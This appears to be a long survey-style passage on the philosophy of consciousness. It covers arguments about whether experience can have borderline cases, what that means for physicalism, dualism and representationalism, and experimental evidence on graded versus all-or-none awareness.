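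### Antony: no series from experience to none

Michael Antony turned the intuition into an argument in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006). He argues only that if our concept of a conscious state is precise, and is correct in that respect, then common versions of several familiar theories of consciousness are false, including the theory that conscious states are identical with brain states. The concept must be correct as well as precise because a precise concept could refer to something vague.

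Antony argues that the concept is in fact precise in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). As Schwitzgebel reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone competent with a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of the borderline cases, we must be able to imagine a series in which some part or property changes gradually, as the amount of hair does between a full head and a bald one.
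3. Nothing can play the part of the hair in a series that runs from experience to no experience.
4. So the concept of a conscious state is not vague.

Antony supports the third step by considering two kinds of feature that might lead gradually from no experience to some. Having a point of view, or a state with a felt quality, already guarantees experience, so neither can play this role. Physical and functional features can change gradually, but they aren't part of our concept of experience. Physicalists, dualists and idealists (who think that reality is fundamentally mental) all use the same concept while disagreeing about what experience depends on.

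The removal series illustrates Antony's point. We can easily picture a row of brains with fewer and fewer particles, but nothing in our concept of experience indicates where the borderline cases would be. When we picture a row of men with less and less hair, by contrast, we can see roughly where the borderline cases of baldness are.

Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but finds the argument flawed. If a vague concept only needs some feature that all its cases share, the requirement is too weak, because existing would be enough. If changes along a single dimension must explain why each case is clear or borderline, the requirement is so strong that it may exclude "bald". Simon adds that someone might think the concept of a conscious being requires functional complexity. Complexity comes in degrees, so it could play the role for "conscious" that the amount of hair plays for "bald".

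### Simon: showing why a case is borderline

Simon replaces Antony's requirement with the requirement that every borderline case have a positive characterization, a description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker what makes the case borderline. "Five feet ten" is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary European men, and "earns about $200,000 a year" is one for "rich" in some settings. "Borderline case of tallness" doesn't count, because it labels a case as borderline without showing why.

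A complete physical description of a system partway down the removal series would include where every particle is and how signals travel. If this description were a positive characterization of borderline experience, someone who knew it and the rules for using the word "experience" could work out that the system was a borderline case, and therefore that it didn't definitely lack experience.

But Simon thinks nobody could work that out, because zombies are conceivable. A zombie is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. If we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, then for any physical description, we can't rule out by reasoning alone that it describes something that definitely feels nothing. So no physical description can show why a system is a borderline case of experience, whether it describes a slug, a person in a minimally conscious state, or a signal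 that reaches almost enough of the brain.

Simon then considers descriptions that aren't purely physical:

- Suppose that experience is identical with brain oscillations at roughly 40 cycles a second, and that some creature is a borderline case of having them. It follows that the creature is a borderline case of experience, but Simon thinks this again only tells us that the case is borderline.
- Suppose that a creature definitely feels either pain or nothing, and that it is vague whether it feels pain. We would then need a positive characterization of that kind of borderline pain, which is just as hard to find.
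- Suppose that a person hears quieter and quieter sounds through headphones until they can't tell whether they heard anything. This is compatible with an exact cutoff that the person can't detect.

Many physicalists admit that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. That is enough to resist the usual zombie argument against physicalism, which relies on inferring that zombies are possible. It doesn't help against Simon, because his argument has no premise about whether zombies are possible.

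A physicalist can compare experience with water. Simon accepts that a mixture of 75 percent water and 25 percent of a lookalike liquid may be a borderline case of water, though people who had never heard of molecules couldn't have known this. Perhaps a partly broadcast signal is also a borderline case of experience, and scientists will have to discover this. Simon replies that the rules for using "water" determine which facts about a liquid matter, even if speakers disagree about those rules. He thinks too few rules connect "experience" with anything physical, which is why even experts can't deduce one from the other.

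To resist Simon's argument, physicalists must therefore find such a rule, deny that every borderline case has a positive characterization, or deny that zombies are conceivable. The last option is difficult for anyone who has already granted that zombies are conceivable.

Simon leaves two possibilities open. First, our word "experience" may have hidden features, particularly if Russellian monists are right that experience depends on inner qualities of matter for which we lack concepts. New concepts might then let us describe borderline cases. Second, he limits his conclusion to vagueness and does not address the radical kind of indeterminacy in which a word fails to settle on one meaning. Papineau's whale-oil indeterminacy seems to be of that kind. Antony concludes in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument fails.

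### Goff: looking for ways to make the word precise

Goff aims his argument only at property dualists who think vagueness lies in language. On that view, a word is vague because our use of it doesn't settle which of several precise meanings it has. "Tall", for example, could mean at least six feet tall or at least six feet one.

The argument also depends on transparency, the claim that having the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. To explain this, Goff supposes that being spherical is David's favorite property. Thinking of it only as "David's favorite property" doesn't reveal what it is for a thing to have that property, but thinking of it as having every point on the surface at the same distance from the center does. Goff says that property dualists must treat the concept of consciousness like the geometrical concept. If it were like "David's favorite property", a physicalist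 could say that zombies are conceivable only because the concept doesn't reveal the physical nature of consciousness.

Goff then argues that if "conscious" is vague, its meaning is indeterminate between several sharpenings. Anyone with a transparent concept of consciousness knows what it means to call something conscious, so they could discover the sharpenings by reflection. But when we reflect, he argues, we don't find any.

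The search for a more exact meaning of "has some experience" fails. Suppose we require an experience at least as vivid as the faintest audible sound. Anything slightly less vivid would still be an experience, so we have only defined a stronger kind of experience. The same happens if we require an experience to last a certain time or contain a certain amount of detail. Goff finds only one candidate that is even vaguely plausible, a range of more and less demanding functional descriptions. A property dualist can't accept it, because physical facts settle what functions a system performs but, on the dualist's view, don't settle whether it has experience.

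Perhaps there are sharpenings but we lack the concepts for them, just as someone might have a concept of red without concepts of particular shades. Goff replies that if vagueness is indecision between sharpenings, a person who didn't know the sharpenings wouldn't fully know what the word meant, so their concept wouldn't be transparent. He also thinks it unlikely that better reasoners could find sharpenings we have missed, because the task is to understand one of our own concepts, not to do difficult mathematics.

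Schwitzgebel doubts that even a transparent concept would reveal so much. Someone may know that gold is the element with 79 protons, which is presumably its essence, without knowing how to classify an atom whose nucleus is splitting. Only a very strong form of transparency would guarantee that we know about every such case in advance. Goff can answer that borderline cases of gold involve physical processes that we could learn about, whereas a property dualist doesn't think learning more physics would reveal new sharpenings of "experience". This answer seems good for a dualist, but physicalists have no reason to accept transparency, and Goff explicitly exempts Papineau for this reason. A dualist could also escape the argument by holding that vagueness lies in the world itself.

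### Imagining a state that isn't definitely like anything

Schwitzgebel's main reply to Antony and Simon is that people who try to imagine borderline experience are attempting something incoherent. They want to know how it would feel for a snail to be a borderline case. But if the snail is a borderline case, there isn't definitely any way it feels, so any definite feeling they imagine must be wrong. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald.

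Dreamless sleep is a simpler case that supports him. Nobody can imagine it from the inside, because on the usual view it isn't like anything, yet we don't conclude that everyone dreams all night. So our failure to imagine a state from the inside is poor evidence that it never occurs. A critic can reply that we understand dreamless sleep well enough as the absence of experience, while borderline experience is supposed to be neither presence nor absence. That difference is real, but the critic must then rely on something other than the failure to imagine how the state feels.

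Antony anticipated a reply like Schwitzgebel's, that we can't picture borderline cases merely because we can't introspect them. He answered that a failure of introspection doesn't show that the boundary is vague, and that imagining the boundary means imagining what the states on either side of it are like. Schwitzgebel accepts the first point, because he argues for borderline experience from the graded basis of experience, not from introspection. He thinks the second just repeats the incoherent demand.

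Schwitzgebel is also willing to concede that full competence with a vague concept requires a good grasp of its borderline cases. In that case, he says, we may not be fully competent with the concept of experience. But people in 1500 succeeded in talking about gold and planets even though their concepts of them were poor. He suggests that if borderline states mattered more in everyday life, we might have a word for them, such as "mizzy".

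Ryan McElhaney, a philosopher whom Schwitzgebel thanks, raised a more specific worry. One man can be closer to bald than another even when both clearly have hair. But it isn't obvious that one clearly conscious state can be closer than another to having no experience. If none can, experience doesn't seem to have a boundary that we could approach gradually.

Schwitzgebel offers two answers. The first is that some vague words have few cases near the edge. Cars, buses and bicycles are equally clear examples of vehicles, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline one. The second is that less vivid or less widely broadcast states may be closer to the edge after all. He doesn't want his argument to depend on the second answer, and the first seems more useful for animals than for the removal series. That series goes from a clear case to a clear non-case one particle at a time, so a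 physicalist would expect many of the clear cases to be near the edge.

### From the inside and from the outside

Papineau makes a related point in his review of Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He borrows Nagel's distinction between two ways of imagining a conscious state. We can imagine it sympathetically, by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it, or we can picture or think about it from the outside.

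Papineau suggests that if someone tries to imagine borderline experience from the inside, their imagining should resemble it and so be borderline conscious too. At best, it would be indeterminate whether they had succeeded. His argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because an imagined state can differ a lot from the real one. For example, a person can vividly imagine hearing a sound so faint that they would hardly notice it.

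Papineau's point about the outside view is stronger. Suppose experience is a representation that is ready to guide thought and action. We can easily conceive of a representation that is only borderline ready, and that would be a borderline case of experience. Tye would object that our concept of experience is precise and so can't be the concept of such a representation. But this objection assumes the precision that our failure to conceive of borderline cases was supposed to establish.

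Mogensen's account of Joe, whose half-silicon head may or may not still contain brain activity, is a detailed case of this kind. Any experience Joe has would be vivid, so it doesn't help to insist that he must still have a dim one.

Simon could reply that, as in the example of the 40-cycle oscillations, Mogensen's description yields a borderline case only if we assume that experience is identical with a certain kind of brain activity, and no one can establish that by knowing what "experience" means. Someone who finds zombies conceivable can also conceive of Joe with definitely no experience. The deepest disagreement in the dispute is probably about what counts as imagining a borderline case. Mogensen and Papineau think it is enough to describe one using a theory that might be true, while Simon thinks we must be able to see why the case is borderline from our understanding of the word "experience".

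### Could borderline cases be unknowable?

Another response is that borderline cases may exist even if nobody can recognize them. Geoffrey Hall makes this kind of criticism in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022). Papineau recommends it for its detailed account of how vagueness in experience could prevent definite knowledge of the borderline cases. Schwitzgebel says Hall uses the logic of vagueness to criticize Antony and Simon.

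A short argument shows why a defender of borderline experience might take this route. Let $Bp$ mean that it is borderline whether $p$ is true, and let $Dp$ mean that $p$ is determinately true. Now assume a kind of verificationism about vagueness, on which someone could always find out that a borderline case is borderline:

1. If $Bp$, then someone could know that $Bp$.
2. Nobody can know something unless it is determinately true.
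3. So if $Bp$, then $D(Bp)$.

Every borderline case is then a definite borderline case, which rules out borderline cases of "borderline". Suppose it were borderline whether some system was a borderline case of experience. By the same reasoning, it would be determinate that this was borderline, so the system would determinately not be a *definite* borderline case. But if step 3 is itself determinately true, only definite borderline cases are borderline cases. The system would therefore determinately not be a borderline case, which contradicts the supposition.

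If the argument is sound, the borderline region has two exact edges. Most people who believe in vagueness think this is false of both heaps and experience, so they have a reason to reject the first step. Those who deny higher-order vagueness, such as Wright and Raffman, can accept that step. Simon's requirement seems to have a similar problem, because he says that a fully competent speaker who knew which rules of use apply only to borderline cases could tell which cases were borderline.

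A critic can defend a weaker principle, that we should be able to recognize a borderline case in the middle even if some near the edges are unknowable. We can do this for baldness, even though nobody can say exactly where the borderline cases begin. The logic of vagueness doesn't explain why we can't do it for experience, so a defender of borderline experience still needs an explanation specific to experience, such as Schwitzgebel's point about imagination or the lack of an established theory of consciousness.

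### The comparison with life

Physicalists often compare the concept of experience with that of life. Papineau says that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they believed that living things contained a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked. Biologists no longer believe in the vital force, and most people now accept that viruses are borderline cases of life. Papineau suggests that our conviction that experience is precise may similarly depend on a mistaken dualist picture of the mind.

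Tye rejects the comparison. He says that if our concept of experience changed in the same way, we would have to conclude that experience had never existed. It seems absurd to say that nobody has ever felt anything, whereas we can sensibly say that there was never any vital force.

Papineau replies that Tye has assumed what he needs to prove. In the comparison, experience corresponds to life, not to the vital force. Biologists gave up the vital force without concluding that nothing was alive, and we might likewise give up the idea that experience is non-physical without concluding that nobody has experiences. This answers Tye's objection as he states it, but someone who accepts transparency will say that we can't separate experience from our idea of it in this way.

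Antony accepts part of the comparison. He thinks people in 1750 weren't disposed to regard anything like a virus as a borderline case of life, and that their concept of life later changed. Our concept of experience might also change as scientists learn more. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks he and Antony needn't fundamentally disagree, since a concept that is precise today could still refer to something vague.

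Simon objects that Antony conflates two possibilities. We might someday use the word "experience" for a new, vague concept, or we might discover that our current concept was vague all along. Only the discovery would show that the present intuition is wrong. If we merely gave the word a new meaning, the intuition could still be right about what we mean now.

Viruses suggest what such a discovery might involve. They carry genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host cell. People who know this can see why a virus is a borderline case of life, because they already associate life with reproduction and growth. Nobody can yet point to facts about a snail, or about a brain with half its particles missing, that would explain in the same way why it was borderline whether it felt anything. Simon expects that no physical facts ever will, while Schwitzgebel expects that a correct theory of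 consciousness would gradually make such cases familiar.

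## Can experience be precise if its physical basis is vague? What each theory must give up

If Simon is right that nothing could be a borderline case of experience, the removal series becomes an argument against physicalism. As a brain loses particles, every physical property that scientists have seriously proposed as the basis of experience goes through borderline cases. On Simon's view experience doesn't, so it can't be any of those properties.

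Let $P$ be one of the candidates, such as making information available throughout the brain. The argument has three premises:

1. Experience is precise, so no system in the series is a borderline case of it.
2. $P$ is vague, and some system in the series is a borderline case of it.
3. If experience and $P$ were the same property, every borderline case of one would be a borderline case of the other.

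It follows that experience is not $P$. The third premise applies Leibniz's law, which says that if two names stand for one thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. The second premise covers only plausible candidates, which excludes precise properties such as having at least $10^{25}$ atoms, since a glass of water has that property too. In his review of Tye for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau says he thinks borderline cases are inevitable for the theories people actually defend.

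Antony directed the argument at functionalism and the identity theory, the view that experiences are brain states. Simon sees the precision of experience as a challenge to physicalism in general. In *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness* (2013), Perkins and Bayne made a related argument against representationalism, which ties each kind of experience to a way of representing the world.

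Antony's targets also include forms of dualism on which experience is a separate property that merely accompanies a complex physical one. A short derivation shows why separateness doesn't help. As before, let $B$ mean "it is borderline whether" and $D$ mean "it is determinate that". Then

$$\text{if } D\big(E(n) \leftrightarrow P(n)\big) \text{ and } B\,P(n), \text{ then } B\,E(n).$$

Suppose it is determinate that a system has experience if and only if it has $P$. If $E(n)$ were determinately true, $P(n)$ would be determinately true, and if $E(n)$ were determinately false, $P(n)$ would be determinately false. $P(n)$ would not be borderline in either case. Perkins proves the general form of this result in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*. A dualist could weaken the law linking $P$ to experience so that it covers only clear cases of $P$, but then nothing would settle whether systems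 in the middle of the series have experience.

### What counts as a color neuron?

A version of the argument known as the functionalist sorites shows how many arbitrary choices an exact boundary would require. Suppose a functionalist says that a person sees one shade of red when 4,001 color neurons are firing and a slightly different shade when 4,000 are. To make this exact, the functionalist has to define a color neuron, perhaps as a cell with at least ten receptors of the right kind. The functionalist also has to define firing. An impulse that travels the whole length of the nerve fiber presumably counts and one that dies out near the start doesn't, but there must be an exact line between them. If one of the 4,001 cells has exactly ten receptors, destroying one receptor would then change the shade the person sees, even if the cell keeps firing as before.

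Engineers face the same problem with transistors, but it rarely matters to them. A transistor might represent a 1 when it holds about 1,000 electrons and a 0 when it holds none. Nobody needs to know what 569 electrons would represent, because a working computer almost never gets into that state. Similarly, a functionalist can say that healthy brains stay among the clear cases. This is a good answer for ordinary life, but the removal series passes through the unclear cases too. Engineers can also classify an unclear transistor however is useful, but someone who thinks experience is precise won't accept that a creature's pain depends on what is useful to anyone else.

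In the example of the two shades, if small changes in the brain produce small changes of shade, a continuous range of brain states could match a continuous range of shades without any jumps. The difficulty remains at the edge of the range, where the person stops seeing any color at all.

### If vagueness belongs to words

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what vagueness is. If the world contains vague properties, the argument is valid as it stands. But many philosophers deny that vague properties exist. David Lewis thought it was vague where the Australian outback begins because there are many tracts of land with exact borders, and nobody has chosen one as the official meaning of "outback".

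On this account, the conclusion no longer follows from Leibniz's law. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a well-known example of the mistake. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight. But the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, because the solar system might have had only six. The phrase "the number of planets" would then have picked out a different number, so the contrast is due to the phrase and not the number. Perkins makes a similar comparison for vague terms. It may be undecided which of many exact properties "widely broadcast" picks out, and one of them could be the property that "experience" names.

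So a precise concept and a vague one can pick out the same property, but this helps physicalists less than it might seem. Suppose that "experience" definitely means having a signal reach at least 40 percent of the cortex, while "widely broadcast" could mean reaching at least 39, 40 or 41 percent. The statement "experience is wide broadcasting" is then true if "widely broadcast" means at least 40 percent, and false if it means at least 39 or 41. The argument hasn't shown that the statement is false, but the statement isn't determinately true either, so it can't be the discovery that workspace theorists hope to make. The physicalist has also accepted an exact threshold at 40 percent without an explanation of why it isn't 39.

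The identity between experience and its physical basis would be determinately true if the two terms were vague in the same way, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are. A boy of seventeen may be a borderline bachelor because he is a borderline man, and deciding whether he counts as a man also decides whether he counts as a bachelor. Physicalists who want a determinately true theory should probably say that their terms are related in this way. But then "experience" is vague too, so they have to reject the first premise.

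Other accounts of vagueness give different results. Epistemicists think that $P$ has an exact but unknowable boundary, so for them the argument shows at most that nobody could know that experience is $P$. Chin also lists a view on which the boundary of a vague word depends on the speaker's judgments in each context. That view is hard to combine with precise experience, since whether a mouse feels anything doesn't depend on the context in which someone describes it.

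If vagueness lies in words, there can also be borderline cases of experience without any vague properties. Perkins considers a 1990 hypothesis by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that experience occurs when neurons oscillate at about 40 cycles a second. (Perkins writes megahertz, apparently a slip.) Suppose a fetus's neurons oscillate at 39.87 cycles a second. The fetus definitely has that exact property, but it may be vague whether having the property counts as having an experience.

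Perkins thinks that a developing fetus probably does go through a borderline stage, because otherwise it would become conscious at one exact picosecond, or trillionth of a second. Even the fastest nerve signals, which travel at about 120 meters a second, cover only

$$120 \times 10^{-12} = 1.2 \times 10^{-10} \text{ meters}$$

in that time, which is roughly the width of an atom. It is hard to see what could happen in a brain during one picosecond that would make all the difference.

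### Could the basis be exact?

A physicalist who holds that experience is precise could look for its basis in fundamental physics instead of in numbers of neurons. One candidate is quantum entanglement, in which particles share a joint state that can't be broken down into a separate state for each particle. Mathematically, a joint state either splits into separate ones or it doesn't. Some larger structures are exact in the same way. A network is either connected or not, and one held together by a single link is still connected.

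The network also shows how easily an exact structure can have borderline cases when its parts are inexact. Whether a network of neurons is in one piece depends on which neurons count as linked, and a connection between two neurons can lose receptors until it is unclear whether it is still a link.

Entanglement avoids this problem but has another. If any entanglement is enough for experience, the boundary isn't arbitrary, but almost everything has experience, because particles generally become entangled when they interact. That is close to panpsychism. If experience requires a certain amount of entanglement, the physicalist needs an exact figure, which looks as arbitrary as the ten receptors. The same choice arises for other precise quantities. Zero is a natural cutoff but tends to include far too much, and a higher cutoff can exclude salt and water only by relying on an unexplained number.

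Such a theory would also have little connection to brain research, which mostly concerns whole neurons and groups of neurons. Physicists generally expect entanglement across large parts of a warm brain to break down much faster than neurons can signal.

### Exact experiences and inexact perception

Perkins and Bayne's argument concerns which experience a person has, not whether she has any. They define representationalists as holding that every specific kind of experience corresponds to some property that perception attributes to things. For example, a person has the experience of seeing a certain red exactly when her vision presents something as having that color.

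The two authors imagine a woman named Avril looking at a dark red canvas near the edge of her visual field. They describe a series of possible situations in which the canvas is slightly less red each time, until it is bright orange, while Avril's perception of it stays the same. Her perception of its color is clearly accurate at the start and clearly inaccurate at the end. It would be very odd if one exact shade separated the two, so somewhere in the middle it is vague whether her perception is accurate.

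If all properties are exact, as Lewis's view of vagueness suggests, the canvas has an exact color in each situation. The vagueness must then concern which exact range of colors Avril visually attributes to it, and she does not determinately attribute any single range. But it is also never vague, on this view, whether she has a given kind of experience. If representationalism were determinately true, she would therefore determinately attribute the range of colors that matches her experience. Since she does not, representationalism is not determinately true on this view.

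The precision in this argument comes entirely from a theory of vagueness, so the argument doesn't rely on comparing experience to a light or on anyone's failure to imagine borderline cases. The precision is also limited, because it may still be vague whether one of Avril's exact properties counts as an experience, as in the case of the fetus. A representationalist who accepts borderline experience therefore still has to answer Perkins and Bayne.

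One possible answer is that vague properties exist, although Lewis and the philosopher Michael Dummett both found that idea unintelligible. Another is that representationalism is true but not fully determinate, which Perkins and Bayne call "deeply mysterious". In Perkins's account of what this might involve, the word "attributes" could stand for either of two exact relations. Whenever Avril has this experience, she stands in one relation to a certain range of reds and in the other to a slightly different range. Whichever relation the word means, some range of colors goes with the experience. But the two relations would have to vary together in every possible case, and each would completely explain the same experience.

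Perkins and Bayne's argument is compatible with half of representationalism. Attributing a certain color might guarantee a certain experience, even though having that experience doesn't guarantee attributing that color. This is probably the least strange of the three answers, but it gives up the exact match between experience and representation that most representationalists want.

### What each theory gives up

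Physicalists have an obvious reply to the argument from precise experience, which is to deny that experience is precise. This is harder for people who hold other theories.

| Theory | Most natural answer to the series | Main cost of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-state identity | Borderline experience | Experience isn't all or nothing |
| Functionalism | Borderline experience | The same, and a weaker case for silicon minds |
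| Representationalism | Borderline experience | The same, and the match with perception still needs repair |
| Russellian monism, reductive | Borderline experience for the whole brain | Inner qualities don't make the boundary sharp |
| Russellian monism, non-reductive | A sharp threshold, or experience everywhere | The same kind of exact laws as property dualism |
| Property dualism | A sharp threshold, or experience everywhere | Arbitrary laws, or conscious salt |

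Brain-state theorists probably have the least to lose. They already think that science can tell us surprising things about experience, and its having blurred edges would be one of them. But relying too heavily on the vagueness of the word "conscious" can be risky. According to *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism*, "conscious" is an indeterminate term, and people who deny that there is any consciousness differ from physicalists who accept it only about how to make the term precise. If so, "there was never any experience" and "experience ended in borderline cases" could describe the same row of brains. On the illusionist's way of making the word precise, however, even the intact brain has no experience. It would then seem indeterminate whether anyone has ever had an experience, which is much harder to believe than that slugs are borderline cases.

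Functionalists can give the same answer as brain-state theorists, but doing so weakens one of their best arguments, which is Chalmers's about silicon neurons. They would be accepting one of the two assumptions Mogensen needs to resist that argument, and he concludes that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials from ours could have experience. Functionalists can still reject his other assumption, neural holism, and they may have other reasons for their view. But they can't use Chalmers's argument as though experience must either survive, fade gradually or vanish suddenly.

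Representationalists need to explain what makes a brain state represent something. Some appeal to how the state varies with its causes. As particles are removed, a state that used to respond to red objects will do so less and less reliably, so it becomes unclear whether it still represents red. Tye's consciousness* would add a precise ingredient, but it would also bring back a sharp threshold, at the point where the whole brain loses consciousness*.

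Russellian monists believe that matter has inner qualities that physics doesn't describe. The philosopher Adam Pautz argues that their view comes in a reductive and a non-reductive form, and that neither helps with the puzzle of consciousness. The removal series supports his argument. If a person's experience is just a suitable arrangement of inner qualities, those qualities may be exact, but "suitable" still has borderline cases. If the experience is something further that the arrangement produces, there must be laws about which arrangements produce it, and those laws must be exact for experience to be precise. Treating the inner qualities themselves as experiences puts some experience in every particle, but the choice between the two forms remains for the brain as a whole.

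The problem is hardest for property dualists, the only targets of Goff's own argument. Physicalists can avoid it by denying transparency. But if Goff is right that dualists need transparency, dualists can't dismiss experience's apparent precision as a misleading feature of the concept of experience.

Perkins reaches a similar result without mentioning transparency. His target is strong dualism, on which every fundamental property is either physical or a kind of experience, never both, and every kind of experience is fundamental. Suppose that it were vague whether some property of a fetus was a kind of experience. Perkins argues that there are no borderline cases of being fundamental, since nobody seems able to construct a sorites series from a fundamental property to one that isn't. That leaves two possibilities:

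- If the property is definitely not fundamental, it is definitely not a kind of experience.
- If it is definitely fundamental, it is either physical, and so definitely not a kind of experience, or a kind of experience, and so definitely not physical. In neither case is it a borderline one.

One might object that fundamentality can be vague in special cases. For example, "before" and "after" can each be defined in terms of the other, so perhaps one of them is fundamental but it is vague which. Perkins answers that this happens only when a property has a counterpart like this, and there is no reason to think the fetus's property has one.

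A dualist could avoid a sharp boundary at an exact picosecond by weakening the theory to accept borderline experience. Weak dualists, as Perkins calls them, allow that some properties are borderline between being physical and being experiences. But then dualism isn't determinately true of those properties, and the theory loses some of the distinction that made it dualist. Alternatively, there might be a third category of fundamental properties, neither physical nor definitely kinds of experience, which science has yet to discover, though nobody has any other reason to believe in them.

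Howard Robinson, a different philosopher from the Robinson who commented on Goff, uses vagueness to argue that a person isn't a physical object at all. As Zimmerman explains one of his arguments, composite physical objects are inevitably vague, so they are partly products of how we conceptualize the world, and a person can't be such a product. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle whether an immaterial person would lose contact with the shrinking brain at the removal of one exact particle or through a range of cases in which it was vague whether the connection remained.

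## What brain research shows about sudden and gradual loss of experience

Experiments can show whether experience tends to vanish abruptly or to fade when brain activity changes slightly, but nobody can test the answers to the sorites argument by removing atoms from a living brain one at a time. Even if an experiment traced the end of experience to the loss of a single neuron, that neuron would contain something like $10^{14}$ atoms, and the same question would arise about removing those. Schwitzgebel argued that if experience began suddenly, other things should change suddenly at the same moment, and neuroscientists can look for such changes. Many of their experiments concern awareness of a single word, shape or sound, while others concern people who lose consciousness altogether.

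### Seeing a word clearly or not at all

When people search a rapid stream of images for two targets, they often miss the second if it comes a few tenths of a second after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used it to hide words and asked participants to rate how visible each word was on a continuous scale, but participants used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word as well as they would have outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

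*The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* (Asplund and colleagues, 2014) found that changing the delay between the targets changed how often people saw the second one, but not how precisely they saw it. If the blink dimmed their experience of the second target, those who saw it should have seen it less precisely. The blink therefore seems to make the experience less frequent without making it dimmer.

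These results fit the global workspace theory, which holds that a signal either triggers activity across the brain or dies out. But the pattern depends on how experimenters hide the stimulus. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) collects the conflicting results. People also gave few middle ratings when experimenters hid numbers with a mask, an image that closely follows the stimulus. But Sergent and Dehaene themselves found middle ratings when they hid words with a mask instead of the blink. Other researchers found them with masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes, and a follow-up to the original blink experiment found them with words too. Overgaard, Rote and colleagues, in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, compared ways of reporting what one sees, because the method might affect the answer.

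A 2025 experiment suggests why masks and the blink might differ. Thirty people looked for an illusory triangle while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp (EEG). The researchers adjusted the masks until people did equally well with a mask and during the blink. According to *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, the two still disrupt awareness in different ways. Removing particles from a brain would presumably weaken its signals, which seems more like masking an image than distracting the viewer. So the blink, which provides the clearest all-or-none results, may be a poor guide to the removal series.

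### Ratings in between

The main tool for studying partial awareness is the Perceptual Awareness Scale. *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008) describes how its inventors showed people simple shapes for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and let each person devise their own scale. Everyone chose a scale with several points, and most agreed on four labels, which run from seeing nothing to seeing a clear image.

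Tagliabue, Mazzi and colleagues used the scale with 12 people in *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* (2016). Each person completed 1,320 trials, most of which showed a faint gray patch for 34 milliseconds. The researchers had adjusted the patch's brightness so that people noticed it about half the time. Participants first said whether the patch was lighter or darker than the background, guessing if necessary, and then rated their experience.

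| Rating | Share of trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 42.7% | 51.2% |
| Brief glimpse | 22.7% | 72.8% |
| Almost clear experience | 22.9% | 85.7% |
| Clear experience | 11.8% | 95.8% |

People chose one of the two middle ratings on almost half the trials, and their accuracy rose with each step. This looks gradual, but accuracy alone can't rule out an all-or-none process. Suppose that on every "brief glimpse" trial, the person really saw the patch either clearly or not at all. If $s$ is the share of clear trials, then

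$$51.15 + (95.81 - 51.15)\,s = 72.82, \qquad s \approx 0.49.$$

A roughly even mixture of clear and blank trials would therefore give the same accuracy. The weakness of this explanation is that people would have to keep describing both clear and blank experiences as brief glimpses.

Brain recordings from these experiments also look graded. Tagliabue and colleagues found two responses, about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the patch, that grew larger with each higher rating. In *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed magnetic recordings from 17 people who had seen a square or a diamond for a thirtieth of a second. Neighboring ratings had more similar brain patterns, whichever shape people saw. If the four ratings were separate states, the pattern for "no experience" should be as different from "weak glimpse"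 as from "clear experience". The researchers checked that noisy data alone didn't explain the result. But both analyses averaged many trials with the same rating, so a mixture of clear and blank trials that changes with the rating might also produce these results.

Whether awareness looks graded also depends on what else a person is doing. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, showed people photographs for a tenth of a second at eight levels of contrast. While judging whether each scene was indoors or outdoors, the participants also had to find a letter, which was easy in some blocks and hard in others. For each person, the researchers fitted the average clarity rating at contrast $x$ with the curve

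$$f(x) = a + \frac{b-a}{1+e^{(c-x)/d}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest ratings, $c$ is the midpoint, and a larger $d$ means a gentler slope. On such a curve, the rating climbs from a tenth to nine-tenths of its range over a distance of about $4.4d$. The average $d$ was 0.018 with the easy letters and 0.029 with the hard ones, so the climb took about 8 percentage points of contrast in one case and 13 in the other.

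Awareness seems to become more gradual when people have less attention to spare. However, supporters of the workspace theory can explain gradual ratings without giving up the idea that awareness is all-or-none. Kumar and Srinivasan describe the partial awareness hypothesis, which holds that a picture's color, shape and meaning can enter awareness separately. Each might enter all at once, while the person's overall impression improves in several steps.

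### One sound, two kinds of brain response

To distinguish a graded process from an all-or-none one, we need to know how much responses vary from trial to trial. Suppose people give a faint sound an average rating of 5 out of 10. They may have half-heard it every time and always answered 5, or heard it fully half the time and answered 10 on those trials and 0 on the rest. The average is the same, but the spread is very different. If people hear a sound fully with probability $p$ and otherwise not at all, the standard deviation of their ratings is

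$$10\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which rises to a peak of 5 when $p$ is one-half and falls to zero when the sound is always or never heard. A graded process doesn't have to produce such a peak.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for this peak in 20 people. They played vowels in continuous noise at five levels of loudness and asked the listeners to identify each vowel and rate how well they heard it. Every participant's ratings varied most near the threshold of hearing. At those levels, the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale.

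EEG recordings showed a similar split. For about the first 250 milliseconds, louder vowels produced more brain activity, and the responses didn't divide into two groups. From then until about 700 milliseconds, the same vowel produced high activity on some trials and low activity on others. When people didn't hear a vowel, even a fairly loud one, their later brain activity stayed close to its level when no vowel was played. That is hard to explain if unheard vowels just produced a weaker version of the response to heard ones.

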